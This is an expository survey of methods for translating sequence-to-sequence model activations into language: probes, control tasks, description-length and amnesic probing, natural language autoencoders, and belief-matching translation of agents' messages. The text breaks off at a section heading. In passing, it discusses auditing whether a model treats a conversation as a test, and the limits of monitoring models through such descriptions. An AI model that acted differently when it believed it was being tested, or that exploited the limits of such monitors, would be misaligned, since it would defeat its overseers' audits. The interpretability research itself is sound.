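# Translating the internal representations of sequence-to-sequence models into human language

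## What a sequence-to-sequence model stores, and what translating it would mean

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes in one sequence and produces another, such as a Spanish sentence from an English one or an answer from a question. In between, the model stores what it has computed as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. A person can't tell what a vector represents by looking at its numbers.

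Since 2017, several research groups have tried to learn to translate such vectors into ordinary language. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) built a dictionary between short English phrases and the message vectors that artificial agents send one another, and noted that any encoder-decoder model could be seen as a similar communication game. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a vector in a short text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. Much of the recent interest comes from people who audit models and want to learn what the output doesn't reveal, such as whether a model treats a conversation as a test.

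### From words to vectors and back

In the classic design, an encoder turns the input into vectors, and a decoder produces the output from them. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) give the example of translating "the green witch arrived" into Spanish as "llegó la bruja verde", which word for word is "arrived the witch green".

Early models of this type were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry a running vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The text first becomes a row of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a learned vector $x$. At step $t$ the encoder combines the new token's vector with the state left over from the step before. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, give the standard update as

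$$h_t = \mathrm{sigm}(W^{hx} x_t + W^{hh} h_{t-1})$$

where the two $W$ are tables of learned weights and sigm squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1. (Their own model used a more elaborate update, the long short-term memory, which copes better with long gaps.) After "the", the state reflects one word, and after "arrived" it reflects all four. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) describes this last state as a summary of the whole input. The decoder starts from the summary, $v$, and computes a probability for each possible next word given $v$ and the words produced so far:

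$$p(y_1,\ldots,y_{T'} \mid x_1,\ldots,x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T'} p(y_t \mid v, y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1})$$

The decoder outputs "llegó", takes it back as input, and outputs "la". It repeats this until it produces an end-of-sentence symbol. In Sutskever and colleagues' model, $v$ had 8,000 numbers, however long the input sentence was.

A single fixed-length vector is convenient for translating a model's representations into human language, because that one vector has to hold the whole sentence. But *Recurrent Neural Networks (RNNs)* (2019) calls the vector a bottleneck for the model, especially for long inputs. The course notes in Notre Dame's *Natural Language Processing* (2023) cite the computer scientist Ray Mooney's remark that you can't cram the meaning of a whole sentence into a single vector.

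Attention lets the decoder draw on a separate vector for every input position, instead of one vector for the whole input. Researchers first added it to recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then removed the recurrence, kept the attention, and called the result the transformer. A transformer processes all the positions of its input in parallel, where a position is one token's slot in the sequence. Every position passes through a series of layers. In each layer, attention computes how relevant the other positions are to this one and adds a mixture of their contents, weighted by relevance. A small network then transforms each position separately. The original encoder had six layers and used 512 numbers per position. If each of the four words in the witch sentence is one token, the encoder's layers produce 24 vectors, and the later vectors for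 "witch" may contain information about "green".

Each of those vectors is an activation: the numbers that a model holds at one layer and one position while it processes a sequence. In a transformer the activation that matters most is the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as a plain sum. Leaving some rescaling steps aside, the stream after layer $l$ is

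$$h_l = h_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \cdots + o_l$$

with $h_0$ the token's initial vector and $o_k$ whatever layer $k$ added. Information that one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it. It need not concern the token at that position either, since attention moves material between positions all the time. And the individual numbers have no meaning of their own. One could rotate the entire space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically, so there is no hope of going down the list and finding out what the 17th number is for.

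In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the transformer as now the standard architecture for large language models. Many of these models have no separate encoder and continue a text from left to right. They still count as sequence-to-sequence models in a broad sense, because the prompt is an input sequence and the continuation is an output sequence. According to Notre Dame's notes, a language model can translate by treating the source sentence, a separator and the target sentence as one text and finding the most probable way to finish it. Sutskever and colleagues had already described their decoder as essentially a language model conditioned on the input, and they counted question answering as a sequence-to-sequence task.

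In the newer design, each new token can draw on every earlier position at every layer, so no single vector has to carry the whole input. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a 1,000-token prompt gives it 96,000 residual-stream vectors, and researchers have to choose which to translate. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a typical choice, taking the residual stream at a single token in layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open model. Such a vector depends only on the text up to that token.

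### Three ways to describe one vector

Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A natural way to reach the answer, Austin, is to go from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, build their argument on this case, which they take from earlier work on the model Claude Haiku 3.5. It is a good example because the word "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer. Let $h$ be an activation from the middle of the model, at the last token of the prompt, and assume that it encodes Texas along with much else.

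One can classify $h$ with a probe, a small classifier trained on many labeled activations to predict one property. A probe for Texas would compute a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ and return a score, say 0.97. Someone has to choose the property before training, and the probe's score covers only that property.

Researchers can also split $h$ into features. A feature is a direction in activation space that they take to stand for one property, and the aim is to write $h$ as a sum of a few features, perhaps a large amount of "Texas", some "capital cities" and a little "end of a question". Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024, *Mechanistic?*). Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of directions and must rebuild each activation from only a few of them.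 The directions have no names, so a person or another model has to look at the texts on which a direction is strongest and guess what they share.

One can also put $h$ into words. A verbalizer, usually a language model, takes the activation and writes a description of it, such as "the state where Dallas is, with a city name to follow". Translation here means turning the vector into text that is supposed to have the same content.

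Text is attractive because it can express how things relate to each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a decomposition into features can only yield a weighted sum of items from a fixed vocabulary, and a reader can't tell from "Texas, capital, Dallas" in various amounts which of them led to which. But a sentence also makes several claims at once, and nothing in it marks which part of the vector each claim came from. A probe's score conveys less than a sentence but is much easier to check.

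### No parallel text, and no answer key

Ordinary machine translation systems learn from parallel text, meaning sentences in one language paired with their translations in another. Sutskever and colleagues trained on 12 million English-French pairs, and Vaswani and colleagues on 36 million. Such collections exist because many people know both languages. Andreas and colleagues observed that there is no such collection for vectors, because nobody is bilingual in human language and "neuralese" (their word for the language of message vectors). They added that even if one recorded the messages a person and a network each sent in the same situation, the two messages might serve different purposes, so pairing them would be little evidence that they mean the same thing.

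One easy substitute is to pair each activation with the text the model was processing at the time, which gives a practically unlimited number of pairs. But the text shows only the model's input, not what the model had computed from it by then. Training a verbalizer this way on the Dallas prompt would encourage it to write "Dallas" but not "Texas". Another substitute is to use only activations that researchers have planted information in, so that they know what each one should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that this keeps the training data narrow and relies on generalization for everything else. Still, some substitute is unavoidable, and the methods differ mainly in which one they use.

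The lack of pairs would matter less if one could check the translations. A reader who doubts a translation from French can ask someone who knows French, but there is usually no independent record of what an activation means. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) sorts the claims a description might contain by what would settle them. "The question mentions Dallas" is a claim about the input, which anyone can check in the transcript. "This activation encodes Texas" is a claim about the hidden state, and settling it requires access to the same content that the description was meant to supply. "The model is going to use Texas to find the capital" is a claim about the whole process of computation, as are claims about what a model plans or intends, which matter most to people who oversee models. Denamganaï connects this with an older problem in AI safety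 called eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to find out what a model has represented when its output can't be trusted to show it. In his view, any experiment that labels a description of an activation true or false has either solved that problem or assumed it away.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept the point for their own most interesting use case. They can't observe whether a model believes it is in a test, so they can only check whether the descriptions change when the circumstances do. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* is more cautious still. If a text is described as being about dogs but is actually a baking recipe, the paper doesn't call the description false, because something about dogs might have figured in the computation. This is surely unlikely, as the paper says, but the caution is correct because the recipe shows only what the model was given.

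### Identifying, describing and explaining

A description of an activation can be good in different senses. It may let a reader identify the vector, either by picking it out from others or by rebuilding it. It may accurately state what the vector encodes. Or it may explain what the vector does in the computation.

A false description can still be enough to identify an activation. "A page from a travel guide to Texas" is wrong for $h$, since the Dallas prompt contains no travel guide, but it would probably be enough to pick out $h$ from among activations about witches, recipes and tax returns. A description can also be true but too general to identify an activation, like Denamganaï's example "The model is processing text", which is true of every activation.

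Šekrst and Geld compare two better candidates, "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is", which both correctly describe Texas. On their account, a reader given only the nickname would know which state was active but not why, whereas a reader given the phrase about Dallas could see that the model got from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They admit that the example is idealized, since a real activation carries much more than Texas and the two phrases wouldn't reconstruct it equally well. One might add that "the state where Dallas is" only hints at the explanation, which would be that the model derived Texas from Dallas and that a different state in place of Texas would have led to a different answer. But the distinction is sound, and philosophers of language have long had a version of it. Šekrst and Geld cite Saul Kripke's example of the stick in Paris whose length once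 fixed what "one metre" referred to without giving the term's meaning.

Identification and explanation also need different tests. Testing an identification means giving the description to a person or a program and checking whether they find or rebuild the right vector. Testing an explanation requires intervening on the model, for example by replacing the Texas part of the activation with a California one and checking whether the model now answers Sacramento. Correlation isn't enough, because a probe may find Texas in $h$ with perfect reliability even if nothing later in the model uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the strictest use of "mechanistic" in this field covers only causal claims and excludes work that merely matches activations with inputs and outputs.

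Truth is the difficult case, for the reasons already given, and "faithful", the usual word for it, has more than one sense. Šekrst and Geld call an explanation faithful only if the role it gives to a state is the role that the state really plays. In a wider sense, a claim in a description is faithful if it is true of the activation and based on it, whether or not it explains anything. The second condition is needed because verbalizers have general knowledge. Suppose that $h$ encoded Texas but no longer encoded Dallas. A verbalizer might still write "Dallas" because texts about Texas often mention it. Anyone who checked the transcript would find Dallas there and mark the claim correct, though it was a guess.

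## 2016–2021: Reading encoders with trained classifiers

Researchers used trained classifiers, called probes, to read vectors before anyone built a dictionary for them. A probe outputs only a label, but like a verbalizer, it is trained, so a correct answer from either may come from the activation or from what the

probe or verbalizer learned in training.

### The procedure

To test whether a translation model represents "witch" as a noun in "the green witch arrived", a researcher first trains the model on sentence pairs without grammatical labels. She then freezes its weights, runs thousands of sentences through the encoder, and saves the vector at each word. A person or an automatic tagger labels each word with its part of speech. The researcher trains a classifier to predict this label from the vector and tests it on words from held-out sentences. The classifier receives one vector at a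 time, so it can use information about neighboring words only if the encoder has mixed that information into the vector.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For a vector $h$ it computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $A$ has one row of weights for each tag, $b$ adds a constant to each tag's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training looks for the $A$ and $b$ that minimize

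$$\mathcal{L}(A,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

over $n$ labeled words, which penalizes the probe whenever it gives the correct tag $y_i$ a low probability. Some researchers prefer a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which puts one or two hidden layers between the vector and the scores. An MLP can detect combinations of numbers that a weighted sum can't.

### What probes found in translation models

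In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight used the hidden vectors of a neural translation encoder to predict syntactic properties of English source sentences. According to *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020), they found that the vectors even encoded full parses, the trees that show how words group into phrases. This was striking because this kind of translation model trains on plain strings of words.

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) studied how encoders represent the structure of words. They trained recurrent encoder-decoders with attention on translated TED talks, then trained an MLP with one hidden layer on the encoders' frozen vectors. On Arabic, this probe tagged 80.3% of words correctly when the encoder took in whole words, and 93.7% when it built each word from its characters. The gap was widest for words that did not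 appear in the training data. This makes sense because Arabic writes "the" as a prefix and marks many plurals with a suffix, and an encoder that works from characters can pick up both. In a two-layer encoder, the first layer gave better tags than the second, although adding the second layer improved the translations.

Two years later came a much larger study with encoders of up to four layers and linear probes. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019), in *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, compared each probe with a baseline that ignores the vectors and picks the most frequent label for each word or pair of words. For encoders that translated English into German, the accuracies were:

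| Property to predict | Baseline (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.1 | 95.8 |
| Syntactic role of a word (a detailed tag) | 72.1 | 91.9 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 67.1 | 93.4 |
| Semantic class of a word | 84.2 | 93.4 |
| Semantic relation between two words | 57.3 | 81.5 |

The baseline already reaches 90% on part-of-speech tagging, so the results on grammatical relations are better evidence than the high part-of-speech score. Word structure was easiest to read from layer 1, while grammatical relations were usually easiest from layer 4, especially between distant words. In a sentence about a battle that erupted after gunmen fired on troops, the probe on layer 1 gave "after" a tag that usually belongs to prepositions, but the probe on layer 4 correctly tagged it as introducing a clause.

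The effect of the target language is less clear. Both studies trained encoders on the same Arabic sentences with different translations, and the vectors were best for tagging Arabic when the target was English, then German, then Hebrew. This is the reverse of what one might expect, since English has the least word structure of the three. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that translating into English is easier, so the model learns better representations overall. But they cite a similar experiment by another group with contrasting results, and on semantic classes their own encoders differed by only about half a percentage point between target languages. *Encodings of Source Syntax* calls the evidence mixed, and it would be unwise to draw conclusions from it.

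An English autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input sentence, did so almost perfectly. Yet a linear probe on its fourth layer predicted semantic classes with only 82.1% accuracy, compared with 88.1% or more for the translation models. The autoencoder's vectors must together contain nearly the whole sentence, or the decoder couldn't rebuild it, so the information needed to work out the classes was present but not in a form that a linear probe could use. Probe accuracy therefore measures how accessible a property is to a certain kind of classifier, and a low score doesn't show that the information is missing.

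### Control tasks

A high score has the opposite problem, since a powerful probe may work out the property for itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a vector preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They proposed to measure this with a control task, which uses the same vectors and the same set of tags but assigns the tags at random. Each distinct word gets one random tag and keeps it everywhere. If "witch" draws "adverb", every "witch" in the training and test sentences counts as an adverb. No language model has any reason to represent this, so the probe has to memorize it word by word. The selectivity of a probe is then

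$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model whose vectors were then widely used as input for other systems. On ELMo's first layer above the word vectors, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the MLP did nearly as well on the random ones. It has over a million weights, against about 46,000 for the linear probe, which gives it much more capacity to memorize. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, the usual remedy for memorizing, which switches off random parts of the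 network during training, didn't help.

The MLP often labeled "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, then combined them itself. If so, the combination came from the probe rather than from ELMo.

Selectivity improves on bare accuracy, but it assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) casts doubt on that assumption. Its method obtains the tags by prompting the language model instead of training a separate classifier, yet it reached 74.48% on random tags. It had the lowest selectivity of the methods compared, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the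 control task itself. Under a control task, "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorization, unlike in tagging real language.

Hewitt and Liang also noticed that memorizing random tags requires recognizing the word, which some layers make easier than others. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the word's identity, so it isn't clear which layer represents parts of speech better.

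### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort it takes to reach it. Imagine that Alice has the vectors and their tags, that Bob has only the vectors, and that Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, the cost is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

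Alice needs one bit to send a tag if the probe gives it a probability of one half, and almost none if the probability is close to one. Bob doesn't have the probe, so she also needs bits to convey it to him.

In the version that is easier to implement, the online code, she pays indirectly. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the type of probe and how to train it. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags without any model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are $K$ possible tags. Both now train the same probe on those tags and use it to encode the next block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until they reach the end of the data. If $B_1, \ldots, B_S$ are the blocks and the first one holds $n_1$ tags, the total is

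$$L^{\mathrm{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{j-1}(y_i \mid h_i)}$$

where $p_{j-1}$ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first $j-1$ blocks. If the vectors have a clear structure with respect to the tags, the probe learns it from few examples and the later blocks are cheap. Random tags stay expensive for longer. In the other version, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, and a complicated probe costs more to send than a simple one.

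Description length avoids some misleading results that accuracy gives. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, an MLP scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, which would suggest that the vectors encode the random tags better. Description length reversed this ranking. The variational code took 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones, and the online code took 173 and 302. Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy favored the random tags in eight, and description length favored them in none. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, the accuracy ranking of ELMo's two upper layers could also reverse, whereas the layers' description lengths stayed well apart.

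But the two fixes rank those layers differently. The first layer has the shorter description length, at 85 kilobits against 103, while the second has the higher selectivity. These results are compatible because description length depends on how easily a classifier can learn the tags from a layer, by whatever route, while selectivity falls when word identity is easy to learn. Together, the two measures don't give a single answer about where the model encodes parts of speech.

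A short description also does not show that the model learned the property. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones and probed the result. In this experiment, which used different data, describing the tags took 483 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 273 with the first random layer and 209 with the first trained layer. Mixing in context with random weights therefore produced about three quarters of the reduction.

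### Removing the property

None of these measures shows that the model uses the information a probe can read. Belinkov and colleagues concede this, calling their own results correlational. As a way forward, they point to work by Bau and colleagues, who found individual neurons in translation models that tracked tense, gender and number, then changed those neurons' values. This usually changed the tense of the translations as intended, but it was less effective for gender and number.

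Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made such an intervention into a general test. They remove a property from a representation and measure how the model's behavior changes. If the behavior stays the same, the model wasn't relying on the property. The simplest form of removal is easy to picture for a linear probe that scores a property as $w \cdot h$. Subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $w$,

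$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

leaves that probe with nothing to read. A new probe may find the property along another direction, so the subtraction has to be repeated until linear probes do no better than guessing.

Elazar and colleagues applied their method to BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words, to test, for example, whether it needs part-of-speech information for those predictions. Across their analyses, they found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much that property mattered to the task. This is probably the most damaging result for the older studies, because it means that their accuracies, even if correct, can't be used to rank properties by importance.

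Amnesic probing also has limitations. Removing a direction can remove other information encoded along it, so researchers need to compare the drop in performance with the drop from removing random directions. The property can also survive in a form that no linear probe detects, so unchanged behavior is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. A drop larger than the random one shows that the model used the property, but doesn't show how.

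### Probes today, and the question they can't ask

Researchers still use probes, often with the 2019 controls. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds a control task for part-of-speech tagging the same way Hewitt and Liang did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends selectivity as a baseline and takes a high value to mean that a representation encodes the property, a stronger conclusion than the measure supports.

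A control is more useful when it targets the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch them into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat their controls, which is good evidence that they detect more than position. The average margin was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

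Even with controls, a probe's output is limited to the labels it was trained on. A part-of-speech probe with 45 tags returns probabilities for those 45 tags whatever vector it receives, so given the activation from the Dallas prompt, it could return "noun" or "verb" but not "Texas". A researcher who already suspects that the activation represents Texas can collect examples, label them and train another probe. Someone auditing a model can do the same for "the model treats this conversation as a test". But researchers can't train a probe for something nobody has thought of, because they have no labels for it.

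## 2017–2020: Translating messages and encoder vectors by what they refer to

Besides labels, the situations in which a vector occurs are evidence of what it means. Andreas and colleagues studied artificial agents that send each other vectors while playing a game. They translated each vector into the phrase that would lead a listener to the same conclusions about the speaker's situation. This method requires people to supply the phrases, but not to label the vectors or decide beforehand what they might represent.

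### The games and the obvious translation

In each game, two players work together for a shared reward. At every step a player sees part of the situation, receives a message from the other player, takes an action and sends a message back. In the two simpler games, both players see the same pair of colors or bird photographs, and the speaker has to get the listener to pick the right one. In the driving game, two cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals without colliding.

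The agents are recurrent networks, and each message is a vector of 64 numbers. The agents learn by trial and error which actions and messages bring more reward, and nothing in this training favors messages that resemble a human language. For the human messages, Andreas and colleagues used existing collections of color names and bird descriptions, and paid pairs of people to play the driving game with typed messages of one to three words.

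Translating a vector into the phrase that people use most often in the states where agents send it can mistranslate it, because a person and an agent in the same state may talk about different things. In slides for a talk on the paper, Andreas and colleagues show a difficult formula to which one speaker responds "not sure" and another "yes". Pairing messages by co-occurrence would make "yes" a translation of "not sure". In the driving game, an agent might send its exact coordinates when most people would say "in the intersection". Pairing by co-occurrence also favors common phrases, even when they tell the listener little.

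### Meaning as a listener's belief

Andreas and colleagues instead identify the meaning of a message with the belief it produces in a listener. Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes, $x_b$ what the listener observes, and $z$ the message. A listener who knows how often speakers send $z$ in each state can work backward with Bayes' rule:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\, p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x'_a} p(z \mid x'_a)\, p(x'_a, x_b)}$$

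Here $p(z \mid x_a)$ is the probability that a speaker in state $x_a$ sends $z$, and $p(x_a, x_b)$ is how common that pair of observations is. The formula gives a probability for each state the speaker could be in. It applies to both vectors and English phrases, so one can compare the two even though they have no form in common. The formula is an idealization, since neither people nor agents explicitly compute such probabilities, but earlier research had found that this kind of reasoning is a fair model of both.

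To compare two beliefs, Andreas and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another. For each state, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the probability under the first distribution and the probability under the second. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the first distribution. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and infinite if the second rules out a state that the first allows. The score of a translation from $z$ to $z'$ is the expected divergence over the contexts in which the messages occur:

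$$q(z, z') = \sum_{x_a, x_b} p(x_a, x_b \mid z, z')\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, x_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', x_b)\big)$$

A lower score is better. The averaging matters because two messages can have the same effect in one context and different effects in another. If a listener sees a large brown bird and a small gray one, "large" and "brown" produce the same belief, but they would produce different beliefs with most other pairs of birds.

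A small example shows what the score rewards. Andreas (2018), in *Learning from Language*, his dissertation, describes two languages for talking about a square, a hexagon and a circle. One has a word for each shape. The other has only "few", for the square, and "many", for the hexagon and the circle. Suppose that the three shapes are equally common and that the listener has no other information. "Hexagon" then produces the belief (0, 1, 0) over square, hexagon and circle, while "many" produces (0, ½, ½). The divergence is

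$$1 \cdot \ln \frac{1}{1/2} = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

"Few" produces the belief (1, 0, 0), which gives the hexagon no probability at all, so the divergence is infinite. The best translation of "hexagon" is therefore "many", which is vague but true. (Strictly, no state calls for both "hexagon" and "few", so all the weights in the average are zero and the score is undefined. In practice the fitted models give every phrase some probability in every state, which makes the cost large but finite.)

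One could also define a message's meaning by what it makes the listener do. Suppose the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape, and that the circle is small while the other two shapes are large. "Many" leaves the listener unsure which lever to pull. "Few" makes the listener think of a square and correctly pull "large". A translator who cared only about success would therefore translate "hexagon" as "few" and give the listener a false belief. Andreas and colleagues reject this approach because they want people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. This seems right for anyone who wants to audit a model, since a description that leads to good decisions through false beliefs would probably fail once the decisions changed.

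The score isn't symmetric, however. In the other direction, "many" has no acceptable translation, because each word of the first language excludes a shape that "many" allows, which makes the score infinite. A catch-all word such as "shape", which produces the belief (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), would score only $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. Belief matching therefore penalizes a vague translation much less than one that is too specific.

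### Estimating the score

The exact score needs a sum over every possible pair of observations, which is far too many for a real game. Andreas and colleagues approximate it by sampling. For a vector $z$ and a candidate phrase $z'$, the procedure draws $n$ pairs of observations $(x_{ai}, x_{bi})$. For each pair it also draws distractors $x'_{ai}$, which are other states the speaker could have been in, given what the listener sees. It then weights each pair by how likely the two messages are in that state:

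$$w_i = \frac{p(z \mid x_{ai})\, p(z' \mid x_{ai})}{\sum_j p(z \mid x_{aj})\, p(z' \mid x_{aj})}$$

It computes the divergence over only the sampled state and its distractors,

$$k_i = \sum_{x \in \{x_{ai},\, x'_{ai}\}} p(x \mid z, x_{bi}) \log \frac{p(x \mid z, x_{bi})}{p(x \mid z', x_{bi})}$$

and estimates the score as $\hat q = \sum_i w_i k_i$. After repeating this for every phrase on the list, it returns the phrase with the lowest score.

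All of this depends on knowing $p(z \mid x)$, the probability that a speaker in a given state sends a given message. For people, Andreas and colleagues trained a small network on recorded descriptions and games to assign a probability to each phrase on the list. Agents are harder to model because their messages are vectors of 64 real numbers, which almost never repeat, so the probabilities can't be estimated by counting. Andreas and colleagues instead trained a second network to imitate each agent's messages, and added random noise to the messages while the agents were learning. The noise smooths the probabilities by spreading each message over nearby vectors.

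An agent's message depends on its current observation and its memory of earlier steps, but the imitating network doesn't receive the memory. If part of a vector encodes something that happened three steps ago, or a plan the agent formed then, the translation can capture it only as far as it correlates with the agent's current observation.

### What the theory guarantees

The score takes no account of what the listener does, so a translation that preserves beliefs might still lead to bad actions. The first proposition of Andreas and colleagues limits this damage in a simplified game with one message and one action. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward given their belief. If $q(z, z') \le D$, then

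$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward with translation}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\text{reward with a shared language}] - \sqrt{2D}$$

The proof turns the difference in beliefs into a difference in rewards. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two beliefs, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence is at least $2\delta^2$, so the average of $\delta$ over contexts is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching between the original belief and the translated one changes any action's expected reward by at most $\delta$. The listener who relies on the translation picks the action with the highest expected reward under the translated belief. Under that belief, it is at least as good as the action that a listener who shared the speaker's language would choose. Under the original belief, it can be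 worse by at most $2\delta$, because the expected reward of each of the two actions changes by at most $\delta$. The average loss is therefore at most $2\sqrt{D/2} = \sqrt{2D}$.

This guarantee is weak unless the translation is nearly perfect. At $D = 0.5$ the permitted loss is 1, the entire range of the reward, so the proposition guarantees nothing at or above that value. The best translation of "hexagon" has $D = 0.69$. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, $D$ would have to be 0.005 or lower. Andreas and colleagues offer the result as intuition about idealized games.

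The second proposition explains why belief matching can beat co-occurrence. Suppose people play a game with several strategies, and no phrase belongs to more than one of them. For example, some drivers might report absolute positions while others report positions relative to a landmark. If the phrases of one strategy match the agent's messages exactly, with $q = 0$, and all other phrases have a higher score, then belief matching translates every message into that strategy's phrases. This holds even if only a few people use that strategy, whereas co-occurrence would choose the majority's phrases. The proposition follows directly from the definition of $q$, but it covers only agents whose messages have exact equivalents in human use. If no person shares the agent's strategy, belief matching still picks the closest available phrase, which may be a poor match.

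### Colors, birds and cars

The main test was a guessing game. A listener received a translated message and two states and had to guess which state the speaker had been in, so chance was 0.50. Andreas and colleagues compared belief matching with a random phrase and with the phrase that co-occurs most often:

| Game | Direction | Random | Co-occurrence | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | Agent to human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
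| Colors | Human to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Birds | Agent to human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Birds | Human to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Driving | Agent to human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Driving | Human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Belief matching did best in every comparison, and its advantage was largest when translating agents' messages about colors and birds into English. For one pair of birds, the three best phrases for the agent's message about its target were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", which suggests that the agent distinguishes the birds by size and color. For a message about one color, the three best phrases were "magenta", "hot" and "rose".

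The listener who received English was simulated, though. Andreas and colleagues fitted a simple model that scores how well a set of words fits a state, ignoring word order. It agreed with real people's choices 83% of the time for colors and 77% of the time for birds and driving, so small differences in its scores are hard to interpret. With colors, for instance, the simulated listener scored 0.86 on translated agent messages and 0.83 on the original English ones. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a better strategy than people and that translation preserved it. They may be right, but the translations might also just suit a listener that handles single words well. The larger gaps, such as 0.75 against 0.57 for birds, are much more convincing.

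The driving results are weak, with scores of 0.57 and 0.61 that are only a little better than guessing. Agents listening to other agents scored 0.85, so the messages clearly contain more information than the translations convey. In a second test, Andreas and colleagues replayed recorded games by human drivers, translated their messages for an agent in the other car, and measured how well the pair did. The average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with co-occurrence and 1.35 with random phrases, compared with 1.93 for two agents. Pairs completed the task 67% of the time with either belief matching or co-occurrence and 64% of the time with random phrases, so translation made almost no difference to whether the cars arrived. The recorded drivers couldn't react to the agent's messages, so this test also covers only translation into the agents' language.

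Driving takes many steps, and a driver often needs to convey plans and past moves. The imitating network misses this information when it leaves out the agent's memory, which may be one reason for the poor scores.

The method also can't produce a description that isn't on its list. The list held the 50 most frequent two-word phrases for birds, single words that appeared at least five times for colors, and messages that people had sent more than three times for driving. If an agent represented the curve of a beak and no phrase mentioned it, the procedure would still return something, perhaps "black wings", though a high score would at least warn that the match was poor. Andreas and colleagues called this a purely categorical model and left generating new descriptions to future work.

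### Holding the vector fixed and changing the world

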